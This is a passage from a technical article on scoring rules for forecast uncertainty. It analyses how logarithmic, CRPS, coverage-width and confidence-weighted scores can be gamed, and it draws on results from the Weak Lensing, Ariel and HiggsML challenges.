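This is negative while σ² is below E and positive above it, so the penalty is lowest when σ² equals E. E is lowest when x is the mean of the participant's belief, and it then equals the variance of that belief. The best report is therefore the mean and standard deviation of the belief. This holds even if the belief isn't normal, so a participant with a lopsided belief should report the same two numbers, although the score doesn't account for the lopsidedness.

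E includes every source of error. If an instrument has a random error of 3 and a systematic error of 4 in an unknown direction, the right σ is √(9 + 16) = 5. Doubt about one's own accuracy also raises σ. A participant who thinks their typical error is equally likely to be 1 or 3 should state √5, or about 2.24, rather than the midpoint, 2.

### What a misstated σ costs

Stating k times the honest σ lowers the expected log density by

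ln k + ½(1/k² − 1)

per question. The cost in the penalty is twice as large, because the penalty is −2 times the log density.

| Stated σ as a multiple of the honest one | Expected log density lost per question |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 47.20 |
| 1/3 | 2.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 |
| 1.1 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.81 |

Understating σ raises the penalty far more than overstating it by the same factor, because the average squared pull grows without limit as σ shrinks but can fall by at most 1 as σ grows. If σ is one third of the honest value, the average squared pull rises from 1 to 9 while ln σ² falls by only 2.2, so the average penalty rises by 5.8. If σ is three times too large, ln σ² rises by 2.2 and the average squared pull falls from 1 to 0.11, so the average penalty rises by only 1.3.

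Small misstatements of σ still carry only a small expected penalty. An organiser would need about 775 independent questions before the average score gap between an honest participant and one whose σ is 10% too small exceeded twice its standard error. About 28 questions would be enough if the σ were half the honest size.

The average squared pull also gives the correction for a σ that is wrong by the same factor on every question. If the average is 4, the stated values are half as large as they should be, and doubling them gives a better score than multiplying them all by any other factor.

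### Near-certain answers

The logarithmic score puts no limit on the reward for precision. Suppose a benchmark has 99 hard questions, each with an honest σ of 1, and one easy question whose answer a participant can look up. Reporting the honest σ gives an expected penalty of 1 on each hard question. On the easy question, a σ of 10⁻⁶ gives a penalty of about −28, and a σ of 10⁻⁴¹ gives about −189. Halving σ on every hard question raises the total expected penalty by about 160. Stating 10⁻⁴¹ instead of 10⁻⁶ on the easy question lowers it by about 161, which offsets the entire loss.

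Neither σ is dishonest, since someone who knows a value exactly would honestly report a σ of zero. The score is still proper, but each participant's average now depends mostly on how many zeros they typed in σ for one trivial question.

The problem is worse when participants may submit a whole density and the organiser rounds the outcomes. Suppose the silver figure is published to one decimal place. A forecaster can concentrate the probability spread over each step of 0.1 into a spike 10⁻¹⁰ wide at the value that could be published. The density there becomes a billion times higher, which adds 20.7 to the log density without any new knowledge about silver. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge in 2005. It disappears if participants assign probabilities to the possible values instead of densities. A format with one estimate and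 one σ allows only a single peak, so the trick works only for participants who are almost sure which value will occur.

### Floors and caps

An organiser can set a floor by treating any σ below some minimum as equal to that minimum. This keeps the score proper. A participant whose honest σ is above the floor still does best by reporting it. If their honest σ is below the floor, the best σ they can be scored on is the floor itself, and an honest report gives them that. Any other σ below the floor would score the same, so the score is no longer strictly proper there, but nobody gains by misstating anything.

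The minimum allowed σ has to be close to the precision that matters. In an RSI-Bench astrophysics task, solutions estimate the properties of planetary atmospheres with a σ of at least 10⁻⁶, which limits the log density to 12.9 per value. The starter solution averages −2.80 on hidden planets, and the best ordinary solution averages −1.11. Knowing one value exactly would therefore raise the total score about as much as improving eight values from the starter's average to the best ordinary solution's. Atmospheric properties inferred from spectra are unlikely to be known exactly, but a general-knowledge benchmark with the same minimum could easily contain several values that are.

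Caps on the penalty are more dangerous. Suppose the organiser caps the squared pull at 9 to protect participants from a single disastrous miss. A participant whose honest σ is 1 then expects a penalty of 1.00 for reporting it. Stating 0.01 instead raises the squared pull to the cap almost every time but lowers ln σ² by 9.2, so the expected penalty falls to −0.35. Smaller values of σ lower it further, without limit, because the squared pull can no longer grow to offset them.

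Capping the whole penalty does less damage, but only on questions where the honest penalty is well below the cap. With a cap of 5 and an honest σ of 1, the best σ to state is about 0.89. On a question with an honest σ of 20, ln σ² is already 5.99, so an honest participant gets the maximum penalty whatever the outcome. Stating a σ of 1 instead gives them a 9% chance of a lower penalty and no risk of a higher one.

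### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids unlimited rewards without a floor or a cap. It takes the Brier score for the claim that the value is at or below some threshold, and adds this up over all thresholds. For a normal forecast with z = (t − x)/σ, the result is

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The score has the same units as the quantity. As σ shrinks to zero it becomes the absolute error, so the best possible result on any question is zero, and a question that everyone can answer exactly adds nothing to anyone's total.

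Here is how three values of σ would score with an estimate of 120 million ounces of silver.

| Stated σ | Logarithmic penalty if the deficit is 117.6 | Logarithmic penalty if it is 170 | CRPS if it is 117.6 | CRPS if it is 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 280.0 | 1.4 | 48.3 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 36.8 |
| 300 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 70.1 | 73.4 |

For a large miss, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows with the square of the error. Suppose a participant states a σ of 1 on 100 questions, and this σ is correct for 99 of them, but their estimate on the last is off by 10. That miss roughly doubles their expected average logarithmic penalty, from 1 to 1.99, but raises their expected average CRPS by only 16%, from 0.564 to 0.653.

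This mildness weakens the incentive to be careful. With a normal belief, halving the honest σ raises the expected CRPS by 8%, while doubling it raises it by 16%. Claiming complete certainty raises it by only 41%, less than the 47% for tripling σ. The CRPS thus penalises overstating σ more than understating it by the same factor, whereas the logarithmic score does the reverse, so an organiser who worries mainly about overconfidence has a reason to keep the logarithmic score.

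The CRPS also makes the choice of units matter again. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, derive the expected penalty of an honest normal forecast under several scores. For the CRPS it is σ/√π, so the most uncertain questions dominate an average. Under the logarithmic score, the least uncertain questions can dominate instead. If a benchmark mixes very different quantities, the organiser has to rescale them before averaging the CRPS, or make sure that none is almost certain before averaging logarithmic scores.

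### The Weak Lensing challenge

Cosmology contests can use the logarithmic score fairly safely, because noise in the data keeps anyone from knowing an answer almost exactly. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, describe a NeurIPS 2025 competition based on the way matter bends the light of distant galaxies. From simulated maps of this effect, entrants estimated two properties of the universe, the density of matter and how strongly it clumps together, and gave a standard deviation for each. They had 25,856 training maps from 101 simulated universes. The organisers ranked them by

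score = −average of Σ[(x − t)²/σ² + ln σ² + 1000(x − t)²],

where the sum covers the two properties, the average covers the test maps, and higher is better.

The extra squared error does not contain σ, so it does not affect the choice of σ. It is lowest on average when x is the mean of the entrant's belief, which is also the best estimate under the rest of the formula, so the score stays proper. Gneiting and Raftery note that sums of proper scores are proper in general. Fishkov and colleagues point out that squared error on its own is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores σ.

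The extra term increases the penalty for a poor estimate. If both properties had the same correctly stated σ, a score of 11.7 would correspond to a σ of about 0.024. An entrant who correctly stated a σ of 0.1 would score only 2.8 points worse per property under the logarithmic part alone, but the added term widens that gap to about 12 points. Dai and colleagues suggest that organisers could also scale the term by the range of each property, so that neither counts for more merely because its values vary more.

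The leading entries were evaluated on 6,000 new maps of the original 101 universes and on 4,020 maps of ten universes that no entrant had seen. Coverage here is the share of true values within one stated standard deviation of the estimate, which should be about 68%.

| Test maps | Entrant | Score | Relative squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar universes | Cmbagent | 11.703 | 0.103 | 70.0% |
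| Familiar universes | Transatlantic Dream Team | 11.654 | 0.104 | 70.9% |
| Familiar universes | Shubhojit | 11.599 | 0.103 | 65.8% |
| Unseen universes | Shubhojit | 11.361 | 0.097 | 66.2% |
| Unseen universes | THUML | 11.051 | 0.105 | 67.3% |
| Unseen universes | jagoncalves | 11.037 | 0.107 | 66.8% |

The organisers' baselines had scored between 4.58 and 8.68 on the public test maps. Across all entries on the final leaderboards, coverage ranged from 64.5% to 72.3%. If errors are normal and each entrant's σ was wrong by a constant factor, each σ was within about 9% of the right value and entrants lost at most 0.03 points as a result. Shubhojit won on the unseen universes by 0.31, and lower squared error accounts for most of that margin. The stated uncertainties were good enough that accuracy largely decided the order, although overall coverage cannot show whether each entrant gave larger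 σs to harder maps.

Cmbagent, a team that relied mainly on AI agents to propose and build its models, came first on the familiar universes but missed the top three on the unseen ones. The public leaderboard used the same 101 universes as the training data, so entrants who used it to tune their models risked fitting those universes too closely. Dai and colleagues treat the five entries behind Shubhojit on the unseen universes as tied, because ten universes are too few to separate them.

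Shubhojit trained his networks on a different formula from the one used to rank him. In the example he gives from his tuning, ln σ² has a weight of 2, the squared pull a weight of 1 and the plain squared error a weight of 0. Doubling the weight on ln σ² encourages overconfidence, although he describes the term as discouraging it. The expected value of 2 ln σ² + E/σ² is lowest when σ² is half of E, so a network that fits this formula perfectly outputs a σ 29% too small. With normal errors, the range within one such σ of the estimate would contain the truth only 52% of the time, and the score would worsen by about 0.6 points, twice his winning margin.

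His actual coverage of about 66% shows that the submitted σ values were not that small. Averaging the outputs of five networks may explain part of the difference, because the average estimate is usually more accurate than any single one, but the average σ does not shrink accordingly. He credits the adjustable formula with raising his score from 9.82 to about 11.6. Entrants may train on any formula, proper or not, and the ranking still favours those with the best estimates and the most accurate σ.

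### The Ariel Data Challenge

The Ariel challenge uses the same logarithmic score but rescales it. Each of the 283 estimates per planet is the share of starlight that the planet blocks at one wavelength. Mugnai, Yip and colleagues (2026), in *A public dataset of Ariel simulated observations*, add up the log densities over all wavelengths and planets to get a total L, and then compute

score = (L − L_ref)/(L_ideal − L_ref).

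The reference forecast always gives the mean and standard deviation of the training data. The ideal forecast gives the exact truth with a σ of 10 parts per million (ppm), which is below the smallest uncertainty the instruments could theoretically achieve.

Suppose the reference has an honest σ of 1,000 ppm. The ideal forecast's log density is then higher by ln 100 + ½, or about 5.1, per value. An entrant with an honest σ of 50 ppm would score 0.59. Halving every σ would lower that score to 0.43, and doubling every σ would lower it to 0.52. Even an entrant with an honest σ of 10 ppm would score only 0.90, because the ideal forecast also has no error.

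The formula sets no minimum for σ, so without noise in the data, an entrant who was exactly right and stated a σ of 1 ppm would score well above 1. Mugnai and colleagues say that scores lie between 0 and 1, which requires raising negative results to zero. Their printed formula takes the minimum of zero and the ratio, which would give zero to every entry better than the reference, so they evidently meant the maximum. This makes all entries worse than the reference tie at zero, so an entrant who expects to be among them can gamble on a tiny σ without risking a lower score.

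Like other skill scores, this one can be improper, but the distortion should be small because the organisers compute totals over roughly 750 test planets before taking a single ratio.

Mugnai and colleagues report squared error alongside the score, and the two measures differ on how well a method works for unfamiliar planets. Their better baseline network scored 0.502 on planets like those in its training data, with an error measure of 86 ppm. On the test planets, which had different atmospheres and sometimes different stars, the score fell only to 0.425, while the error measure rose to 542 ppm. About 35 planets with very deep transits had errors above 1,000 ppm, which partly explains the large rise in average error.

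The network's σ hardly changed between the familiar planets and the test planets. Multiplying every σ by 0.7 raised the score on the familiar planets to 0.519, and multiplying by 1.4 raised the score on the test planets to 0.457. The stated uncertainties were therefore too large on the familiar planets, where the network was accurate, and too small on the test planets, where it was not. Mugnai and colleagues advise against such corrections, because a factor chosen for one data set may not suit the next.

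Entrants in a contest with a public leaderboard can find a factor for rescaling their σs without seeing the answers. They can submit the same estimates two or three times, with every σ multiplied by a different known number each time. They can then calculate the average squared pull from the changes in score, and its square root is the best common factor. Multiplying every σ by this factor makes σ more accurate on the public test planets, but the private ones may need a different factor.

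Some of the strongest entries adjusted σ in a separate step. One solution in the 2024 NeurIPS contest reached 0.692 on the public leaderboard with a network that predicted an average σ, which its developers tuned carefully to avoid overfitting. In the 2025 contest, which used a revised metric, Horikita and Takaito estimated σ by quantile regression and then trained a second model to rescale it, as *7th Place Solution* describes. NeurIPS's *Ariel Data Challenge 2025* reports that none of the 2024 solutions, even the highest ranked, met the Ariel mission's performance thresholds.

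*NeurIPS2024 Ariel Data Challenge* (Blanchard, Casino and Gierschendorf, 2025) reports the average σ for each of seven versions of an entry that did not finish near the top. The first version had an average σ of 235 ppm and scored 0.38 on the private leaderboard. The sixth averaged 27 ppm and scored 0.45, and the seventh averaged 37 ppm and scored 0.50. The seventh had scored 0.66 in the team's own tests on the training data, so its estimates, its σ or both were worse on planets outside that data.

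They also calculated that a perfect σ, equal to the actual error on every value, would have raised that 0.66 to 0.80. Most of this gap is unavoidable rather than a result of poor uncertainty estimates. Even a forecaster with normal errors and exactly the right σ would gain 0.64 in log density per value by learning the size of each error afterwards. If the reference σ is 1,000 ppm, that is about 12 of the 14 percentage points.

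## Scores built from average coverage and average width

Engineers and physicists often judge a set of intervals by its coverage, which is the share of intervals that contained the outcome, and its mean width. Both numbers are easy to explain to people who use the forecasts, such as power grid operators. Neither is enough on its own, and *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) makes this point about coverage. An obvious remedy is to combine them in one formula that rewards narrow intervals and penalises coverage that differs from the nominal level.

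Unlike the interval score, which penalizes the distance of every miss, a score built from average coverage and average width only counts the misses. Because it also doesn't matter which questions the misses fall on, a participant can choose where to miss.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Abbas Khosravi and colleagues introduced the best-known formula of this kind around 2010 and used it for forecasts of electricity demand, electricity prices and wind power. Write w for the average width, usually divided by the range of the outcomes, c for the coverage and p for the nominal level. The coverage width-based criterion, or CWC, is

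CWC = w if c is at least p,

CWC = w × [1 + exp(η(p − c))] if c is below p.

Lower scores are better. The constant η controls how harsh the penalty is and is often set to 50. At that value, the penalty multiplies the score by 2 when coverage is just below the nominal level, by 2.6 when it is one percentage point below, by 13 at five points, and by 149 at ten.

The sudden doubling produces odd rankings. Suppose one method's 90% intervals have an average width of 0.3 and cover 89.9% of outcomes, while another's have an average width of 0.6 and cover exactly 90%. The first method scores 0.62 and the second 0.60, so the second ranks higher even though its intervals are twice as wide. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a study of wind power forecasting, raises a similar objection and proposes a modified formula.

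The doubling also penalises honest participants for bad luck. Someone with calibrated 90% intervals will see their measured coverage fall below 90% in nearly half of all tests. If they give 1,000 independent intervals, and their beliefs are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, their expected CWC is about 1.74 times their average width. Widening every interval by 6% raises the true coverage to 92% and makes a shortfall unlikely. The expected CWC then drops to about 1.08 times the honest width, so a participant who knows the formula will overstate their uncertainty.

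A much cruder trick works because the formula multiplies the penalty by the width. A participant who answers every question with a single point has an average width of zero and so a CWC of zero, which is the best possible score, even if every answer is wrong. An organiser can easily spot this and can prevent it by adding a small constant to the width.

### Pinson and Tastu's counterexample

The deeper problem survives such repairs. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, demonstrated it with a forecaster who knows exactly how the outcomes behave. Each outcome is an independent draw from the density

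g(x) = 12(x − ½)², for x between 0 and 1.

This density is highest at the two ends and zero in the middle. The probability of an outcome at or below x is

G(x) = 4(x − ½)³ + ½.

Setting G(x) to 0.05 and 0.95 gives the ends of the perfect central 90% interval, 0.017 and 0.983, so its width is 0.966. Its coverage is 90%, so there is no penalty and the CWC is also 0.966.

A second forecaster ignores the density and picks each interval at random. With probability 90% they give the full interval from 0 to 1, which always contains the outcome. Otherwise they give the single point 0.5, which never does. Their coverage is also 90%, but their average width is only 0.9, so their CWC is 0.9. They beat the perfect forecaster even though their intervals contain no information about any individual outcome.

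Pinson and Tastu's figures assume that coverage is exactly 90%. In a real test, both forecasters would sometimes fall short of 90% by chance, but the second could avoid that risk by giving the full interval on exactly nine of every ten questions.

The interval score reverses the order. At the 90% level it charges 20 times the distance of each miss.

| Intervals | Average width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected interval score | CWC |
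|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.966 | 0.017 | 0.98 | 0.966 |
| Full or empty at random | 0.900 | 0.750 | 1.65 | 0.900 |

Outcomes outside the perfect forecaster's interval miss it by at most 0.017. The second forecaster's misses average 0.375 because most outcomes lie far from the middle.

Changing η or the shape of the penalty cannot fix the CWC. Both forecasters have the same coverage, so any formula that uses only coverage and average width, and prefers narrower intervals when coverage is equal, will rank them in the wrong order. The root mean square of the widths, which the 2019 wind study also lists, gives wide intervals more influence, but the random forecaster still scores better, with 0.949 against 0.966.

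The example depends on its unusual density. If the density instead rises linearly from zero at each end to a peak at ½, the honest 90% interval is only 0.684 wide and easily beats the random mixture. A defender of the CWC could reasonably object that few real quantities avoid the middle of their range.

Pinson and Tastu criticized two wind power papers that had used the CWC to decide which forecasting methods were better. They argued that the results were difficult to judge, since a ranking under an improper score may not reflect the quality of the forecasts. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in the same issue of the journal with a two-page note, *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. They analyse how the CWC had affected the intervals in the two papers and discuss other ways of constructing and evaluating intervals.

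*Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) still uses the criterion as its primary measure, with η set to 50, because it balances narrow intervals against high coverage. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats the interval score as more suitable because it also penalises misses in proportion to their distance from the interval.

### Moving coverage from hard cases to easy ones

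A participant can exploit these formulas if some questions are harder than others and the participant can tell which. This works without an unusual density or random answers.

Suppose a contest asks for 68.27% intervals. A participant's beliefs are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the questions (the easy ones) and 10 on the other half (the hard ones). The honest intervals reach one standard deviation to either side of the estimate, so they are 2 wide on the easy questions and 20 wide on the hard ones, and the average width is 11.

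Suppose the participant moves a little width from a hard interval to an easy one. At the ends of the honest intervals, the density of the outcome is 0.242 on an easy question and 0.0242 on a hard one, so the added width covers ten times as many outcomes as the removed width did. Coverage rises while the average width stays the same, and the participant can use the extra coverage to shrink the hard intervals further.

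The exchange pays until the densities at the ends are equal, which gives the following intervals.

| | Honest width | Honest coverage | Width after the exchange | Coverage after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2.0 | 68.3% | 4.4 | 97.3% |
| Hard questions | 20.0 | 68.3% | 10.3 | 39.3% |
| All questions | 11.0 | 68.3% | 7.3 | 68.3% |

The average width falls by a third and the overall coverage does not change. The intervals are now misleading on both kinds of question, and most misleading on the hard ones, where the participant knows least. A reader who relies on the stated level would expect the interval for a hard question to contain the outcome about two times in three, but it does so only two times in five.

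The exchange worsens the participant's expected interval score from 16.8 with the honest intervals to 19.6 with the altered ones, because the misses on the hard questions are now frequent and large.

How much a participant can gain depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the hard questions are only twice as uncertain as the easy ones, the best exchange reduces the average width by 5.5%. That may still be enough to swap the ranks of two close competitors.

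Pinson and Tastu note that researchers had used the CWC to tune models as well as to judge them. Because the exchange lowers the score, a model tuned to minimise the CWC can learn to make it without anyone intending this, just as the width-minimising method in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation shrank its intervals to points when uncertainty was greatest. For wind power, such a model could give the narrowest intervals, relative to the real uncertainty, in the hours when output is hardest to predict.

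An organiser can detect the exchange by grouping the intervals by stated width and computing each group's coverage. In the example, the narrower half would cover 97% of outcomes and the wider half 39%.

Forecasters can also game a proper score if difficult cases are dropped from the average. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends the interval score but computes it only for finite intervals, since some of the methods it compares can produce infinite ones. If a contest did the same, the participant in the example could lower their average score from 16.8 to 3.05 by giving an infinite interval on every hard question. The paper reports the share of infinite intervals separately, so its readers would notice, but the trick would still improve the participant's place in a ranking based on the average alone.

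### The HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge

*FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge Competition* (Bhimji, Calafiura and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, that ranked entrants by the average width and coverage of their intervals. Each simulated experiment imitated about two weeks of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, with roughly 1,000 Higgs events of the relevant kind among more than a million others. Six unknown biases, such as a slightly miscalibrated detector, distorted the data. For each experiment, the entrants' programs had to estimate the signal strength, μ, with a 68.27% interval. μ is the number of Higgs events divided by the number that the standard theory predicts.

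The organisers considered other scores first. Diefenbacher's *Uncertainty Metrics* (2023), a set of slides from the design stage, begins with the idea of adding the average error of the estimate to the average gap between that error and the stated uncertainty. As printed, the formula keeps the sign of the error, so an entrant whose errors are as often positive as negative would get the best expected score by stating an uncertainty of zero.

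The final formula, for which higher is better, is

score = −ln[(w + ε) f(c)],

where w is the average width, c is the coverage and ε is 0.01. The function f equals 1 as long as the coverage is within two standard errors of 68.27%. With N experiments, one standard error is

s = √(0.6827 × 0.3173/N),

or about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 experiments. If the coverage lies further out, let d be its distance beyond the edge of this zone, in standard errors. Then f is 1 + d⁴ when the coverage is too low and 1 + d³ when it is too high.

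The zone improves on the CWC because an entrant with perfect intervals avoids any penalty about 95% of the time. Bhimji and colleagues penalise low coverage more because particle physicists regard overstating uncertainty as the lesser fault. With 1,000 experiments, coverage five points too low lowers the score by 1.57, and coverage five points too high lowers it by 1.32. Close to the zone, high coverage is penalised more, because the fourth power used for low coverage is smaller than the cube used for high coverage when the number being raised is below 1. Half a standard error beyond the edge, low coverage lowers the score by 0.06 and high coverage by 0.12.

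The constant ε prevents entrants from winning with intervals of zero width. *Fair Universe Higgs Challenge Scoring and Examples* (Diefenbacher, 2023) explains that without ε, an entrant who submitted single points would have w = 0 and an infinite score, however poor the coverage. With ε at 0.01 and 1,000 experiments, the same entry scores about −10.6. The constant has little effect on intervals of ordinary width, lowering the score of an entry with an average width of 0.5 by 0.02.

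### The results and the tie

*Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading scores from the public phase, and FAIR Universe's *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* page gives the final results.

| Team | Public score | Final score | Final coverage | Final average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 0.878 | −0.582 | 66.8% | 0.460 |
| Ibrahime | 0.823 | −0.576 | 67.0% | 0.497 |
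| Hzume | 0.179 | −2.165 | 66.6% | 0.813 |

HEPHY, a team from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Vienna, led the public phase. Ibrahime, entered by Ibrahim Elsharkawy at the University of Illinois, led HEPHY by 0.006 in the final phase. The organisers resampled the trials to see how much the scores varied by chance, concluded that they could not reliably separate the two, and declared a tie for first place. Hzume, entered by Hashizume Yota at Kyoto University, came third.

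Nothing in the winners' methods suggests gaming. HEPHY trained networks to approximate the probability of the data for each signal strength and set of biases, and derived the interval from those probabilities. Elsharkawy simulated how his estimates spread around each possible signal strength, then worked backwards from an estimate to the strengths that could plausibly have produced it. This procedure, called a Neyman construction, is designed to give the right coverage at every signal strength rather than move coverage between cases.

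### Clipping at the known maximum

The signal strength in the challenge always lay between 0.1 and 3, and the entrants knew this. An entrant whose interval ran from 2.7 to 3.2 could therefore cut it off at 3, making it narrower without losing any coverage. Bhimji and colleagues say this is the only hack they identified.

A rough calculation suggests that the gain from clipping was small but could have affected a close contest. Suppose every interval is 0.46 wide, the errors are normal, the stated uncertainty is right and the signal strength is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. Clipping at 3 would then remove about 0.017 from the average width and raise the score by about 0.04, roughly six times the gap between the joint winners in the final phase. Clipping at 0.1 as well would raise the score by the same amount again.

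A proper score would not have stopped entrants from clipping their intervals to the known limits. Someone who knows that μ cannot exceed 3 has no honest reason to include larger values, and under the interval score, clipping at 3 narrows the interval without increasing the penalty for missing the true value. The problem was the test, which gave entrants a limit that physicists measuring a real signal would not have. Hzume's method used the limits openly. It divided the range from 0.1 to 3 into five equal bins, trained a classifier to pick the right one, and relied on that classifier near the two ends, where its other model was less accurate. The organisers could have removed most of the advantage by simulating signal strengths over a wider range and scoring only those well inside it.

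### What uninformative intervals would have scored

The published formula also makes it possible to calculate how Pinson and Tastu's trick would have fared. Suppose an entrant ignores the data and gives the full range from 0.1 to 3 with probability 68.27%, and a single point otherwise. The average width is 0.6827 × 2.9, or 1.98, and the coverage is on target, so the score is

−ln(1.98 + 0.01) = −0.69.

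This would have had no chance in the public phase, since even Hzume scored 0.179. In the final phase, it would have been only 0.11 behind the joint winners and almost 1.5 ahead of third place.

The fairness of that comparison depends on how the organisers combined the trials, and their documents differ on this. FAIR Universe's *Evaluation* page bases the overall score on total coverage and average width, and describes a final phase of ten sets of 1,000 experiments. Chakkappai and colleagues describe 1,000 trials of 100 experiments, each trial with a single signal strength. FAIR Universe's *Score module* lists a function that scores a batch of intervals, but does not specify how to merge the scores of several batches. Its default ε is 0.001 instead of 0.01, though this changes the leading scores by only about 0.02.

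The organisers probably scored each trial separately and averaged the results, though this is inferred from the published scores and the code could show otherwise. If they had pooled all 100,000 experiments, one standard error would have been 0.15 points. HEPHY's coverage of 66.8% would then have been almost ten standard errors too low, for a score of about −7.45. HEPHY actually scored −0.58, which is between that and the score of about 0.76 it would have received with no coverage penalty.

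If it is right, coverage must have varied greatly from trial to trial. With 100 experiments per trial, the penalty-free zone runs from 59% to 78%, and an entrant with HEPHY's overall coverage would have lost about 0.01 points on average by chance alone. HEPHY lost at least 1.3 points, as much as if coverage in every trial had been 15 percentage points too low. Since overall coverage was close to the target, some trials must have been far below it and others above. Coverage may have depended on the signal strength, or the experiments within a trial may have shared some other condition that made their intervals miss together.

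Random full-or-empty intervals miss independently of the data, so their coverage is close to 68% in every trial and they avoid the penalty that real methods receive when their errors cluster. This explains how an entry with no information could come so close to the winners. Under pooled scoring, it would have beaten both by more than six points.

An entrant who could cover exactly 59 experiments in each trial of 100 would have scored −0.54, slightly better than both winners. This was difficult because the contest's software called each program separately for every experiment, so the program could not keep count. An entrant who chose at random which experiments to cover, aiming for about 65% coverage instead of 68%, could still have expected a score of about −0.67.

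Checking coverage separately at each signal strength would not expose such an entry. He, Krause and Wang (2025), in *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties*, test a later method on the same data with 1,000 experiments at each of nine fixed signal strengths and 50,000 at random strengths. Tests like these can reveal an entrant who gives up coverage at some strengths to gain it at others. Full-or-empty intervals would still pass, because they contain the truth 68% of the time at every strength.

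The interval score would have ranked the uninformative entry last. At the 68.27% level, that entry's expected score is 3.43, where lower is better. A calibrated entrant with normal errors would expect about 0.70 with HEPHY's average width and 1.24 with Hzume's. Physicists still have a reason to check coverage, because their definition of a confidence interval requires the stated coverage at each signal strength, whereas the interval score rewards intervals that are right on average over the strengths in the test. An organiser who wants both can rank entrants by the interval score and require acceptable coverage at several fixed strengths, as long as the requirement is loose enough that honest entrants are unlikely to fail it by chance.

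## Errors weighted by the participant's own confidence

An organiser who collects an estimate and a σ for every question could also let the σs decide how much each error counts. Write eᵢ for the error on question i. The confidence-weighted error is

Σwᵢeᵢ² / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²,

and lower is better. An answer with a σ of 1 counts 100 times as much as one with a σ of 10. The idea is appealing, because someone who makes a rough guess and admits that it is rough loses little if the guess turns out badly. But the formula gives participants no reason to state their general level of uncertainty correctly, and a strong reason to exaggerate the differences between questions.

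### Where the weights come from

Weights of 1/σ² are standard when scientists combine several measurements of one quantity. Suppose two instruments measure the same length with independent errors, whose standard deviations are 1 mm and 3 mm. The simple average of the two readings has a standard deviation of 1.58 mm, which is worse than the better instrument alone. Weights of 1 and 1/9 reduce the standard deviation to 0.95 mm, and no other weighted average does better.

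That argument doesn't apply to scoring. Both instruments measure the same length, so discounting the poor one loses little information. In a benchmark, an accurate answer about silver doesn't help anyone estimate the population of Montreal, so discounting the Montreal answer largely removes that question from the test. The scientist also wants accurate σs, because a wrong σ makes the combined measurement worse, whereas a participant wants a low score and can choose the σs that produce one.

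It helps to split the formula into two factors:

(average of eᵢ²/σᵢ²) × (n / Σ(1/σᵢ²)),

where n is the number of questions. The first factor is the average squared pull, which rises when participants understate their σs. The second is the harmonic mean of the stated variances, an average that depends mostly on the smallest ones, and it falls when participants understate their σs.

### Two defects

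If a participant divides every σ by 100, the first factor rises 10,000-fold and the second falls 10,000-fold, so the score stays the same. The same is true for any other constant. If the errors are normal and the original σs were right, the participant's 90% intervals would now contain the truth about 1.3% of the time, with no penalty. When there is only one question, the stated σ has no effect on the score.

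The other defect is that a weighted average can never be lower than its smallest term. Participants choose their weights before they know the outcomes, so the expected score is ΣwᵢEᵢ/Σwᵢ, where Eᵢ is the expected squared error on question i. Let m be the smallest of these. Then

ΣwᵢEᵢ/Σwᵢ − m = Σwᵢ(Eᵢ − m)/Σwᵢ ≥ 0,

because no term in the sum on the right is negative. The difference reaches zero only if every question with an expected squared error above m has a weight of zero. The best policy is therefore to put all the weight on the question with the smallest expected error. Nobody can state an infinite σ, but a very large σ on every other question comes as close as the participant likes.

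Smaller misstatements of confidence can also improve a participant's expected score. If that score is S and the expected squared error on question j is Eⱼ, the derivative of the score with respect to the weight on question j is (Eⱼ − S)/Σwᵢ. Since lower scores are better, participants gain by claiming more confidence on questions where their expected squared error is below S, and less where it is above.

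### Ten questions

Suppose a participant answers ten questions with unbiased estimates whose true standard errors are 1, 2, ..., 10. The expected squared errors range from 1 to 100 and average 38.5.

| Stated σs | Expected score | Share of weight on the easiest question |
|---|---|---|
| The same on every question | 38.5 | 10% |
| Honest, from 1 to 10 | 6.45 | 65% |
| Honest σs divided by 100 | 6.45 | 65% |
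| Honest σs squared, from 1 to 100 | 1.43 | 92% |
| 1 on the easiest, 1,000 on the rest | 1.00 | over 99.9% |

The honest score of 6.45 lies between the expected squared errors on the second question (4) and the third (9). By the rule above, the participant should start by claiming more confidence on the first two questions and less on the other eight. Once the score has fallen below 4, claiming less confidence on the second question lowers it further.

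With nearly all the weight on the first question, the other nine answers barely affect the score. If the participant is off by 100 on each of them and states a σ of a million, those errors add less than one ten-millionth to the score. If errors are normally distributed, this participant would beat an honest and equally accurate rival in about 97% of contests. A participant whose errors were twice as large on every question could still expect a score of 4 by putting nearly all the weight on the easiest one, and would usually beat the honest rival.

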